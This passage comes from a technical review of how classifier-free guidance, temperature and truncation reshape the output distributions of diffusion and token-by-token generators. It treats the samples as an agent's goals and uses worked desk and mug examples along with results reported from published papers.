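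Under these assumptions, the guided rule at scale γ is exactly the rule that an ordinary, unguided diffusion model would follow to generate a magnified mixture. In the magnified mixture the clusters keep their shares, each centre moves out to μ̄ + γ(μₖ − μ̄), and the covariance grows to γΣ. There is one mismatch: a model of the magnified mixture would begin from noise with covariance γΣ, and the real sampler begins from noise with covariance Σ. Starting points near zero are therefore too common. The guided distribution is the magnified mixture multiplied by a correction for this,

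W(x) = γ^(n/2) · exp[ −((γ−1)/(2γ)) · ‖z(x)‖² ]

where n is the number of dimensions and z(x) is the starting noise from which the sampler arrives at x. The weight is largest for the outcome that grows from zero noise.

In this model, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster from the unprompted average. It also concentrates the samples around a single outcome, the one the sampler would produce if it started from no noise. Nobody chooses this outcome, and a designer could not identify it from the prompt alone.

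Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the concentration has a limit. Around the zero-noise outcome, W falls off no faster than a bell curve with variance γ/(γ−1) in units of Σ, and that variance stays above 1 however high the scale is.

The limit gives less protection than it seems to, because the clusters move apart in proportion to γ while the limit stays fixed. The one-dimensional argument extends to two well-separated clusters of unequal size. If a cluster has share q under the prompt, its share under guidance is Φ(√γ · Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A cluster with 30% of the prompted outcomes keeps 18% at γ = 3 and about 8% at γ = 7.5, and its share goes to zero as the scale grows. The tilted formula would leave it 7% and 0.2% at the same scales. The sampler therefore preserves more variety than the formula predicts in this case,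 but it preserved much less in the mug example, so the formula can err in either direction.

The two calculations disagree about width because of the shared covariance. The mug's variance shrank by a factor of (prompted variance / unprompted variance) for each unit of γ, and this factor is 1 when the two variances are equal. With a single cluster, the model of Pfrommer and colleagues therefore shifts the mean without narrowing the distribution. With two equal clusters at −3 and +3, all variances equal to 1 and γ = 3, their formula moves the typical outcomes to about ±8 and makes each cluster about a third wider. They call the shared covariance unrealistic, since the unprompted distribution would be expected to be considerably wider, and they present the model as a complement to the single-bell-curve results. Presumably both effects operate in a real generator, where the mismatch in width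 narrows each kind of outcome and the pull towards the zero-noise outcome changes how often each kind occurs.

### Tests on image generators

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX Klein and smaller models that they trained on ImageNet. They generated 10,000 images for each prompt or class at each scale and grouped them into clusters. Higher guidance moved the clusters outwards from the unprompted average and had no net effect along random directions. They defined the outward direction by where each cluster ended up at γ = 12, so this movement is weaker evidence than the change in the clusters' shape. At high scales each cluster grew a longer tail on the side facing the centre, as the formula predicts.

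Testing the pull towards the zero-noise outcome required an image of that outcome. Starting a real network from exactly zero noise can give badly damaged images, so the experiment removed only the coarse part of the noise, which determines the layout. It used prompts that gave two kinds of image in nearly equal numbers, such as an animal facing left or right, and generated 512 images at each scale from γ = 1 to γ = 12. A vision-language model labelled the images. As the scale rose, the kind that appeared in the zero-noise image became more common, and the other kind became rarer but did not vanish.

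The paper's main plot shows the five prompts with the largest increases out of the 29 that passed screening, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of its typical size. The prompts also started close to an even split. By the one-dimensional formula, a 55/45 split would become only 67/33 at γ = 12, so one would expect both kinds to survive. Their survival doesn't show that an outcome starting at 10% would survive too.

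### How the weaker kinds of outcome disappear

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains at what point in sampling the rarer outcomes are lost. Its model also has several prompted clusters and one unprompted bell curve, but the clusters are narrower than the bell curve, so the model includes the narrowing that the shared covariance rules out.

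Early in sampling, the noise hides the separate clusters and the score reflects only their weighted average. Guidance strengthens the pull towards this average and moves the average outwards, to γ times its original position. The average lies closer to the bigger clusters, so samples drift towards them before the clusters become distinct.

Once the clusters separate, each has a basin, a region from which samples end up in that cluster. Jin and colleagues prove for two clusters that the weaker one keeps a basin at any guidance scale. Guidance speeds up movement within a basin but doesn't move samples out of it. The weaker cluster loses its share because the early drift has left few samples in its basin. In the last stage, guidance pulls the samples within each cluster closer together, which removes differences in detail.

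They checked this by changing the scale partway through sampling. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance at the start gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, even if they weakened it later. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied layouts and colours. To test the last stage, they took half-finished images of a futuristic city, disturbed them slightly, and finished them with weak or strong guidance. The mean squared error between the finished images was 0.0103 with weak guidance and 0.0025 with strong guidance, where even the flying cars were nearly identical.

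If the tidy desk behaves like Jin and colleagues' model, early guidance determines how often the books go on the shelf, and late guidance determines how much one shelved arrangement differs from another. A designer may want to narrow one of these and keep the other wide, which a single number can't express. Jin and colleagues recommend a schedule that is weak at both ends and strong in the middle. It gave better images than a constant scale at high settings, but it makes the resulting distribution even harder to write down.

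### Does the problem vanish for large images?

An image has far more dimensions than a mug's position, and Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that more dimensions reduce the distortion that guidance causes. They study two classes, each a bell-shaped cluster, whose centres move further apart as the number of dimensions d grows. In this setup, as d goes to infinity, guidance at any fixed scale generates exactly the plain prompted distribution.

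Guidance acts only while the sample's class is undecided. Early in sampling, it pushes the sample towards the requested class. Once the sample is deep inside that class's cluster, the prompted and unprompted scores agree, so the guidance term vanishes. In high dimensions, enough of the process remains to erase the effect of the early push. With fewer dimensions, some of the effect remains, and the mean overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In simulations with 200 dimensions, guidance left the spread unchanged. With 5 dimensions, the spread fell to 0.85 of its original value at γ = 2.5 and to 0.83 at γ = 21.

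This argument probably doesn't describe real generators, so a designer can't assume that turning up the scale leaves the goal unchanged. It assumes exact scores and clusters so far apart that nothing lies between them. A prompt like "a tidy desk" doesn't pick out such a cluster, since desks come in every degree of tidiness, and the prompt may affect only a few of an image's many dimensions. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that guidance reduces diversity in practice, and that a theory with perfect scores can't explain why guided images look better. They suspect that the benefits come from errors in the learned scores.

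Zhao and Schwing (2026) give those errors the largest role, in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*. They trained small models on one-dimensional data with one class around −1 and another around +1, and plotted each sample's path through the denoising steps. Guidance bent the paths away from the decision boundary, the region where a classifier can't tell the classes apart. Changing the classifier while keeping the generator and starting noise the same changed the paths completely. In the 2025 preprint, they also say that an entirely misleading classifier can make the results arbitrarily bad, and that a crude one sent many samples to the wrong class even at a guidance scale of 1.

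They attribute the trouble at a scale of 1 to the original derivation's assumption that noise is added in the same way whatever the label. But that assumption is correct, so training errors seem the more likely cause. Their evidence on real images is also indirect. They trained an extra step that moves generated samples towards the nearest real ones, and the samples improved, but that would probably happen under any theory of guidance.

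The one-dimensional result still suggests a risk with classifier-free guidance, because nobody inspects the implicit classifier it relies on. If the network associates tidy desks with expensive furniture, guidance would steer the robot's goal away from cheap desks, and a higher scale would strengthen this effect.

### Samplers that restore a known target

A designer who wants the tilted distribution can get closer to it with a modified sampler. Moufad and colleagues use the fact that their missing term fades as the noise becomes small. They first generate a sample with little or no guidance, then repeatedly add a small amount of noise and remove it with strong guidance. If the denoising were exact, repeating this would lead to the tilted distribution.

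Adding less noise in each round brings the final variance closer to the correct value, but it takes more rounds to get there. In the mug example, take γ = 3 and a deterministic denoiser, and start from the prompted variance of 1. The correct variance is 0.4. If each round adds noise of variance 0.1, the procedure settles at 0.375 and has reached 0.43 after ten rounds. With noise of variance 0.01, it would settle at 0.397, but after ten rounds it is still at 0.87. Moufad and colleagues divide a fixed budget of steps among the rounds, so the method need not use more compute than ordinary guidance, but each round then gets fewer steps.

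A picture of one kind of desk, such as an untidy one, will also usually show the same kind after a little noise is added and removed. With few rounds, the shares of A, B, C and D would therefore probably stay near their prompted values, including the 10% for D that guidance was supposed to remove. This may be the method's most serious weakness when the pictures are used as goals, although it hardly matters to someone who wants varied, sharp pictures.

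Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the ordinary guided steps and correct the result with weights. They run many samples side by side. At each step, the logarithm of a sample's weight grows in proportion to

γ(γ−1) · ‖prompted score − unprompted score‖²

The sampler then resamples, copying samples with high weights and dropping those with low ones. For the mug, the two scores differ most far from the centre, so outlying positions gain weight, which undoes the excess narrowing. Computing the weights takes no extra runs of the network because guidance already computes both scores.

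The method needs many samples, because it is exact only as their number goes to infinity. Resampling also fills a batch with copies of the same few ancestors, which is a problem when the batch is supposed to show an agent how varied its goal is. Getting independent samples would require running a whole batch for each one and keeping a single member. Skreta and colleagues point out that the other established remedy, extra Langevin steps at every noise level, is exact only with infinitely many steps.

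Both corrections rely on accurate scores from the network, and both target the tilted distribution, which favors whatever is most distinctive of the prompt. They are useful because the designer then knows which goal the samples are meant to represent, but it may not be a goal anyone wants. Plain sampling at γ = 1 also has a known target, p(x|c), and needs no correction.

### What the scale leaves unspecified

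For ordinary guidance, γ = 3 does not fully specify a goal. In the mug example, the typical deviation at that scale is 6 millimetres for the tilted distribution, 5 millimetres for a sampler that adds fresh noise and 2.5 millimetres for a deterministic sampler. The result also depends on the number of denoising steps. When Jin and colleagues held the scale at 9 and raised the number of steps from 5 to 20, the colour saturation of the images fell from 0.59 to 0.48.

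Someone who specifies a goal this way should therefore record the sampler, the number of steps and any schedule along with the guidance scale, and should estimate the distribution by drawing a few hundred samples and sorting them. They would have to repeat the estimate whenever the software changed. People who make pictures routinely switch to a faster sampler, but if an agent matches the samples, the switch could change its goal even when the prompt and guidance scale stay the same.

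## Temperature and guidance in models that generate token by token

Diffusion image samplers apply guidance to noisy images, so their output strays from the tilted distribution. Language models and many other image generators work with tokens instead and give an explicit probability to every possible next token. Temperature and guidance therefore have exact formulas at each token. But an agent's goal is a distribution over whole outputs, and applying the formulas token by token does not adjust that distribution exactly.

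### Token temperature and truncation

The network gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the sampler exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Token temperature divides the logits by T beforehand, which has the same effect as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them:

p_T(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)^(1/T) / Zₜ

Here x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens so far, and Zₜ is the sum of the powered probabilities at that step.

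Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The table applies both methods to invented probabilities for the word after "put the mug on the".

| Next token | Plain | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
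|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| shelf | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.32 |
| tray | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 |
| floor | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation preserves the ratios between the surviving tokens, while temperature changes every ratio. Truncation also sets the probability of the removed tokens to zero, which matters most for a goal because it turns an unlikely outcome into a forbidden one. This is useful for excluding the floor, but top-k also removes the tray, and neither truncation rule distinguishes a rare mistake from a rare but good arrangement.

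### Sharpening tokens does not sharpen whole outputs

Suppose a text can begin with A, with probability 0.6, or with B, with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely endings and B to one. The most probable whole text is then the one that begins with B, at 0.4, since each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.06.

At T = 0.5, a per-token sampler squares the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, so after normalization B's share falls from 0.4 to 0.31. The ten endings stay equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives 0.16 for B and 0.0036 for each of the other ten, or 0.036 in total, so B's share rises to 0.82.

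| | T = 1 | T = 0.5, per token | T = 0.5, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text that begins with B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Each text that begins with A | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| Entropy over whole texts (bits) | 2.96 | 3.19 | 1.30 |

In this example, lowering the token temperature widens the distribution over whole texts. As T approaches zero, the sampler always starts with A and then picks among ten endings, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. A designer who lowers the temperature to narrow the goal can therefore get the opposite result.

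Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sharpening whole texts is equivalent to applying temperature to each token, and prove that the two differ. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the difference comes from the rescaling. Sharpening whole texts divides everything by one constant, whereas token temperature divides by a Zₜ that depends on the tokens so far. After A, Zₜ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and after B it is 1. Dividing by Zₜ therefore favours each text that begins with A by a factor of ten.

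*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that sharpening whole texts favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. The sampler would therefore need information about how each candidate continues, which it doesn't have when it picks a token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the correct rule as token temperature multiplied by a correction for these continuations. The correct rule and token temperature alone agree only on the last token.

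Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings method. Their sampler writes a passage, picks a random position in it, and regenerates everything from there on. It then accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the sharpened probabilities of the two versions, adjusting for how likely each was to be proposed. Given enough rounds, the results follow the sharpened distribution over whole texts. The method requires many extra runs of the network, and long texts can need a very large number of rounds.

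Whether a designer should want this depends on what the ten endings describe. If they describe ten different arrangements of a desk, B is the most common arrangement and a sharper goal should favour it. If they are ten wordings of the same arrangement, that arrangement has a probability of 0.6, and sharpening whole texts penalises it only because people can describe it in many ways. Token temperature happens to give the right answer in the second case, because the first token determines the arrangement, but in general neither procedure applies a temperature to the outcomes themselves.

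### Guidance on logits

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted guidance to language models. Their sampler runs the network twice for each token, with and without the prompt, and combines the log-probabilities:

guided log-probability = log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) + γ · [log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, c) − log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)]

It then rescales the results to sum to one. The scale γ means the same as before. A language model needs no special training for this, because it can already continue a text whose beginning is missing.

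The sampler can subtract the prediction for a second prompt instead of the prediction made without a prompt. Sanchez and colleagues tried this on a chat assistant, with new instructions in the first prompt and the assistant's default instructions in the second. At γ = 3, people judged the guided reply better at following the new instructions 75% of the time.

*Progress by Pieces* (2025) gives the same rule for generators that produce images or music token by token, with a scale s = γ − 1. Guidance is standard in image generators, but according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), few people use it with large language models. Someone who samples goals from a language model will therefore mostly work with temperature.

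Sanchez and colleagues describe the result of guidance as the tilted distribution over whole texts, and *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same claim for token-based images. This is correct for a single token, but over several tokens, rescaling at each step generally produces a different distribution, as it does with temperature.

For example, a description of a desk might start with "books" or "mug", each with probability 0.5 whether or not the prompt asks for a tidy desk. The prompt doesn't affect the next word after "mug", but after "books" it changes the probabilities of "stacked" and "scattered" from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. At γ = 3, guidance on logits still starts half of the descriptions with "books". The tilted distribution starts 74% of them that way, because it gives extra weight to beginnings after which the prompt still matters.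 Guidance on logits leaves out this extra weight, which for "books" is a factor of (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 0.5² = 2.92. The logarithm of this factor is γ − 1 times a Rényi divergence between the prompted and unprompted continuations, the same kind of quantity that Moufad and colleagues found missing from guided diffusion.

### What guidance does to the variety of tokens

Sanchez and colleagues measured the next-token entropy of Falcon-7B, a language model, on about 33,000 examples. Guidance lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the most probable tokens, which changing the temperature never does.

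The paper also tested small code-writing models on 164 programming tasks at a temperature of 0.2. With the smallest model, raising the guidance scale γ from 1 to 1.1 increased the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but γ = 2 cut it to 8.6%. The share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% at γ = 1 to 17.6% at γ = 2. With guidance, the model failed every attempt at many tasks that it had occasionally solved without it. This loss is worrying for a generated goal, because guidance can remove a rare but correct outcome while slightly improving the average result. These scales are far below the 7.5 common for images.

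Guidance can also increase variety, as it did for the mug on the left-handed person's desk. In *Exploring More to Solve More*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a general condition for this, which covers any adjustment that adds a multiple of some signal to the log-probabilities. A small adjustment lowers the entropy if the signal is positively correlated with the log-probabilities, and raises it if the correlation is negative. When the temperature falls, the signal is the log-probabilities, so the correlation can't be negative. For guidance, the signal is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so the correlation can have either sign. Zhang and colleagues start from the unprompted distribution, but their rule can also be applied at γ = 1, where it implies that more guidance raises entropy when the unprompted prediction favours the same tokens even more strongly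 than the prompted one.

The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) states that guidance promotes diversity in text because it suppresses generic replies that ignore the prompt. This may well be true across prompts, since replies to different questions differ more when fewer of them are generic. But guidance can still make replies to the same question more alike, and an agent's goal usually comes from one prompt.

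### Using both settings at once

*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for images made of tokens, in which the sampler applies guidance and then draws the token at a temperature. For one token, the result is proportional to

p(x|c)^(γ/T) · p(x)^((1−γ)/T)

The two exponents add up to 1/T. Guidance alone keeps their sum at 1, and temperature alone does not involve p(x), so neither setting can replace the other.

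If the four states of the tidy desk were four tokens, combining γ = 3 with T = 2 would give 43% for the stack, 40% for the shelf, 15% for the drawer and 1.2% for the untidy desk. This makes an untidy desk about eight times rarer than plain sampling does and also spreads the probability more evenly over the three kinds of tidiness. Neither setting can do both alone, so the combination looks better for a designer who wants a broad goal without the mistakes.

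Experiments on image generators gave similar results. In *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* (2025), stronger guidance improved the Inception Score, which is higher for pictures that a classifier recognises with confidence. Weaker guidance improved FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones and gets worse when variety is missing. The model's predictions were overconfident, and a higher temperature improved FID by restoring variety.

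High temperatures make every unlikely token more likely, including nonsense. If the chance of a bad token at each step rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token output contains none falls from 82% to 13%. *DiverseAR* (2025) addresses a version of this problem in an image generator that works from coarse to fine. A fixed high temperature spoiled the fine detail, so the method uses a high temperature for the early, coarse stages and a lower one later.

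Guidance may promote a very improbable token, and truncation can prevent this. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a cut-off that removes tokens whose probability given the prompt is low, even if the prompt raised that probability a lot. A cut-off based on the guided probabilities could miss such a token, because guidance may already have made it likely. The paper acknowledges that its cut-off departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance, but reports that it worked well in practice.

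### Temperature of the conditioning

Users can also change how strongly the prompt affects the network, without adjusting the output probabilities directly. "Temperature of the conditioning" can mean weakening the prompt's encoding or adding noise to it, as condition-annealed sampling does early in the denoising. This has a different effect from lowering the guidance scale. If the noise erased the prompt in half of the samples, the outputs would be an even mixture of prompted and unprompted ones, and 37.5% of the desks would be untidy, compared with 31% for the tilted distribution at γ = 0.5.

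The phrase can also refer to a sharpness value that the network receives as an extra input and has learned to obey. Chen and colleagues train image generators this way. Their method, guidance-free training, has to solve an awkward problem: nobody has a dataset of guided pictures to train on. They rearrange the guidance formula so that the guided estimate appears as one part of the ordinary conditional estimate, which a network can learn from real pictures:

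conditional estimate = β · guided estimate + (1 − β) · unconditional estimate, with β = 1/γ

For the pixel in the earlier example, where γ was 3, this gives 0.9/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5, as it should.

At each training step, the program draws a random β and gives it to the network along with the noisy picture and the prompt. It mixes the network's output with the unprompted output in the proportions above, and trains the network so that this mixture predicts the noise. The mixture can be right at every β only if the network's own output is the guided estimate. After training, the user sets β directly, and each sampling step takes one run of the network instead of two.

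Chen and colleagues tested this on five image generators, including diffusion and token-based ones. For the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, FID was 9.34 without guidance, 2.11 with ordinary guidance and 1.99 after brief retraining with the new method. For LlamaGen-3B, which generates tokens, the figures were 9.44, 2.22 and 2.21.

They call β a pseudo-temperature. It is the reciprocal of the guidance scale γ, and its effect differs from that of a true temperature. In the desk example, β = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 2 and gives the stack a probability of 53%, whereas a true temperature of 0.5 would give it 69%. The method also affects variety in the same way guidance does. In *SCALE*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on three spiral-shaped classes, and with methods that imitate guidance at a scale of 5, the samples drifted away from the class boundaries and off the spirals.

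Their alternative compares the network's prediction for a real picture with its prediction for one it generated, and pushes the output away from the latter. A second input controls how strongly it pushes. In the spiral test, this sharpened the samples without moving them away from the boundaries. If it works as well on complicated prompts, a designer could remove malformed outcomes from a goal without exaggerating the prompt. However, the version for prompted images still includes ordinary guidance.

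An older approach, guidance distillation, trains one network to copy the combined output of a guided pair. If the developer trains it at a single guidance scale, that scale is fixed in the network. The user then has no setting that recovers p(x|c), and may not know that the goal distribution has already been narrowed.

### Why diffusion models have no simple temperature

A sampler can apply temperature to a language model by raising its output probabilities to a power, but a diffusion model produces only a score at each noise level. Ho and Salimans contrast diffusion models with GANs, which turn a single batch of random numbers into a picture, so drawing those numbers from a narrower range reduces variety. Dhariwal and Nichol tried scaling the score or the added noise instead, but this blurred the pictures even at a temperature of 0.98.

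Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, show why one constant can't work. Suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the sampler should narrow this to 1/3. When the remaining noise has variance s, the right multiplier for the score is

(1 + s) / (1/3 + s)

This factor is 1.007 at s = 100, 1.5 at s = 1 and 3 when no noise is left. Multiplying by 3 throughout pulls far too hard at the start, when the score points towards an average of many possible pictures. That probably causes much of the blur. Reducing the noise by a constant factor similarly suppresses exploration too much early on and too little at the end. In tests on simple shapes, it crowded the samples into the central clusters.

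Xu and colleagues instead use the changing multiplier, which narrows each cluster but keeps the clusters' shares. They call this a local temperature. An ordinary temperature would change the shares as well. In the desk example, a local temperature would make the stacks of books more alike but still leave the desk untidy one time in ten. It therefore controls the spread within each kind of outcome separately from the shares, which neither γ nor an ordinary temperature does. Predictions of depth from a photograph improved when the distribution was sharper, while image generation improved when it was slightly flatter.

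### Text by diffusion

Diffusion models for text have both a guidance scale and a temperature, though in some of them temperature has to be added. In one family, the model denoises a list of vectors, one for each token, and the sampler replaces each vector with the nearest token. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, treats this replacement as sampling at temperature zero. Choosing at random among the nearby tokens gives a higher temperature.

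He tested this on paraphrasing questions. Replacing the vectors with the nearest tokens at every denoising step, rather than only at the end, raised a standard quality score from 30.75 to 34.24. It also made outputs from different random starts more similar, with the similarity score rising from 59.5 to 81.8. Random replacement restored variety and gave better quality than the original method at equal variety, but quality fell quickly once the temperature exceeded 1. Guidance above γ = 1 improved quality up to a point and reduced variety. When he combined replacement with guidance, replacing the vectors first worked better, because guidance pushes them far from any real token.

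The other family, masked diffusion, starts with every token hidden and reveals them over several steps. The network gives probabilities for each hidden token, so a sampler can apply temperature and guidance much as in an ordinary language model. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solve the guided process exactly for very short outputs, assuming a perfect network. With one token, the guided process draws from the tilted distribution. Guidance leaves a class unchanged if it shares no outcomes with other classes, though it does shift clusters in image samplers. If the class does share outcomes, guidance moves probability from them to the outcomes unique to the class, whose relative probabilities stay the same.

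With two tokens, the samples generally no longer follow the tilted distribution. The sampler tilts the first token it reveals without accounting for what that token implies about the other, as in the example of the books and the mug. So guidance departs from its formula whenever the sampler has to choose part of an output before the rest exists, and not only because of the noise in image diffusion.

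Zhang and colleagues object that both settings treat hidden tokens separately and ignore their meaning. Their sampler instead favours tokens that make the parts of a text less redundant. With LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, the share of programming tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 41.1% to 55.8%. More variety helped there because one good attempt was enough, whereas an agent that matches a distribution also has to reproduce the failed attempts.

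### Preference training narrows the outputs first

Developers usually train a language model further on human preferences or automatically checked answers before releasing it, which narrows its outputs even before anyone sets the temperature or guidance scale. Karan and Du review studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their original versions with a single attempt but worse with many, because the trained models' answers varied less. Sanchez and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of Falcon-7B had about the same next-token entropy as the original model run with guidance, although the two favoured largely different tokens.

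At T = 1, sampling from a model that has been trained further reproduces its current distribution, not the one it had before that training. A higher temperature flattens the current distribution but doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. If the training has made "drawer" more likely than "shelf", no temperature will make "shelf" the more likely token again. A designer who wants the original distribution needs the model from before that training.

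## How much variety guidance removes in practice

The formulas predict that guidance usually narrows a distribution, but they don't show how much variety a trained generator loses at the scales people use. Researchers estimate the loss by generating thousands of pictures at each setting and comparing them with real pictures, with the prompt or with one another. Most of their measures use features, lists of numbers that a trained network computes from a picture.

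### What the measures record

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated pictures with real ones. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each picture into 2,048 features. FID fits a bell curve to the features of each set and computes the distance between the two curves. With a single feature, the distance would be

(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

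so lower is better. Samples that vary too much can get the same FID as samples that vary too little, and a shifted mean also raises it.

The Inception Score uses the same network's guesses about the class y of each picture:

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about every picture and the whole set contains many classes. With 1,000 classes, the highest possible score is 1,000. A generator that repeated one perfect picture per class would reach it, so the score doesn't measure loss of variety within a class.

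Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one of a set of balls in feature space, where each ball is centred on a real picture and just reaches a few of its nearest real neighbours. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated pictures. Recall measures whether the samples reach a region, but not how often. If guidance cut the share of generated desks with the books in the drawer from 10% to 1%, recall might hardly change in a large sample, but a robot that matched the target would use the drawer a tenth as often.

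The Vendi score needs no real pictures. One computes the similarity of every pair among n pictures, puts the results in a table with ones on the diagonal, divides by n and takes the eigenvalues λ of that matrix:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the pictures are identical, to the number of pictures, when they have nothing in common. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. The score depends on which network is used to measure similarity. *SPARKE* (2025) compares two ways of pushing samples apart, one of which uses features from the network CLIP. That method scored slightly higher when similarity was also measured with CLIP, but the other scored higher when it was measured with another network, DINOv2.

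CLIPScore, the usual measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and for the text, usually multiplied by 100. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* counts it among the most direct signs that a picture fits its prompt. CLIPScore doesn't measure variety, since a hundred copies of one good picture score as well as a hundred different good pictures.

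For an agent's goal, the more serious problem with all of these measures is that they track variety in features rather than in outcomes. A hundred pictures of stacked books, each with a different lamp, wallpaper and camera angle, would have a high Vendi score, but they all show the same one of the tidy desk's four states, so their entropy over those states is zero. Different outcomes can also look the same, so no measure based on pictures can distinguish a desk whose books are in the drawer from one whose books are in the bin.

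*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to outcomes by measuring variety in named attributes. It gives a generator a prompt that leaves an attribute open, such as "A table in a living room", and a vision-language model estimates how strongly each picture shows a wooden, metal or glass table. An attribute's imbalance is its average score minus the average score of its alternatives. The final figure is 1 minus the mean absolute imbalance, so it equals 1 when all the alternatives are equally common. Equal frequency is an odd ideal for a goal, because most real tables are wooden and a generator that reflected this would score lower. Someone also has to list the attributes in advance, but a designer can then see which ones are missing from the pictures.

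### A sweep over the scale on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans published the classic measurements in 2022. They generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures (128 × 128 pixels, 256 denoising steps) at each of many guidance scales. The table converts their w to γ.

| w | γ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
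| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception Score keeps rising as guidance increases, because guidance makes pictures easier to classify. FID falls at first and then rises well above its starting value.

The most likely explanation is that the unguided samples vary too much. Karras and colleagues argued that a trained network spreads some probability over regions with no real pictures, and that a little guidance removes those samples. More guidance also removes good pictures and shifts the average. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real data. If the unguided samples have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, their distance from the real data is 0.25. If mild guidance brings the standard deviation to 1 and moves the mean to 0.2, the distance falls to 0.04. If strong guidance reduces the standard deviation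 to 0.4 and moves the mean to 0.8, the distance rises to 1.

The results on even smaller pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, fit this account. The unguided model was already close to the data at this size, with an FID of 1.80, and the best scale was only γ = 1.1, with an FID of 1.55.

By this measure, samples of the larger pictures at γ = 2 are already slightly further from the data than samples made without guidance, and people who make pictures routinely use far higher scales. But the minimum at γ = 1.3 doesn't prove that samples at that scale follow the data. FID would also be low if the samples had lost some rare kinds of picture and kept just enough malformed ones to make up the variance. FID also pools all 1,000 classes, so the differences between classes can hide some of the narrowing within each one.

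Ho and Salimans themselves warned that the lost diversity could do harm in applications where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

### Newer generators

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi repeated this kind of sweep on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, in *Initialization is Half the Battle* (June 2026). Their prompts were "a photo of a" followed by an ImageNet class. Recall and the Vendi score both fell as the scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5. At 7.5, the samples reached about half of the real pictures (recall 0.50), and ten pictures of one class had a Vendi score of 4.3. The sweep doesn't go down to γ = 1, so it doesn't show how much variety guidance removes in total.

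Teotia and colleagues found the same trend for named attributes. They tested a 1.9-billion-parameter Meta model on 930 open prompts about everyday objects. The balance score fell from 0.839 at a guidance scale of 2 to 0.809 at 5 and 0.802 at 7.5. The average imbalance (one minus the score) therefore grew by about a fifth, mostly between scales of 2 and 5. But the model also got better at showing an attribute when the prompt asked for it.

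The choice of model mattered about as much as the guidance scale. At a fixed scale of 7.5, the balance score ranged from 0.815 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.785 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer and much larger model. That gap is as big as the one between scales 2 and 5 in Meta's model.

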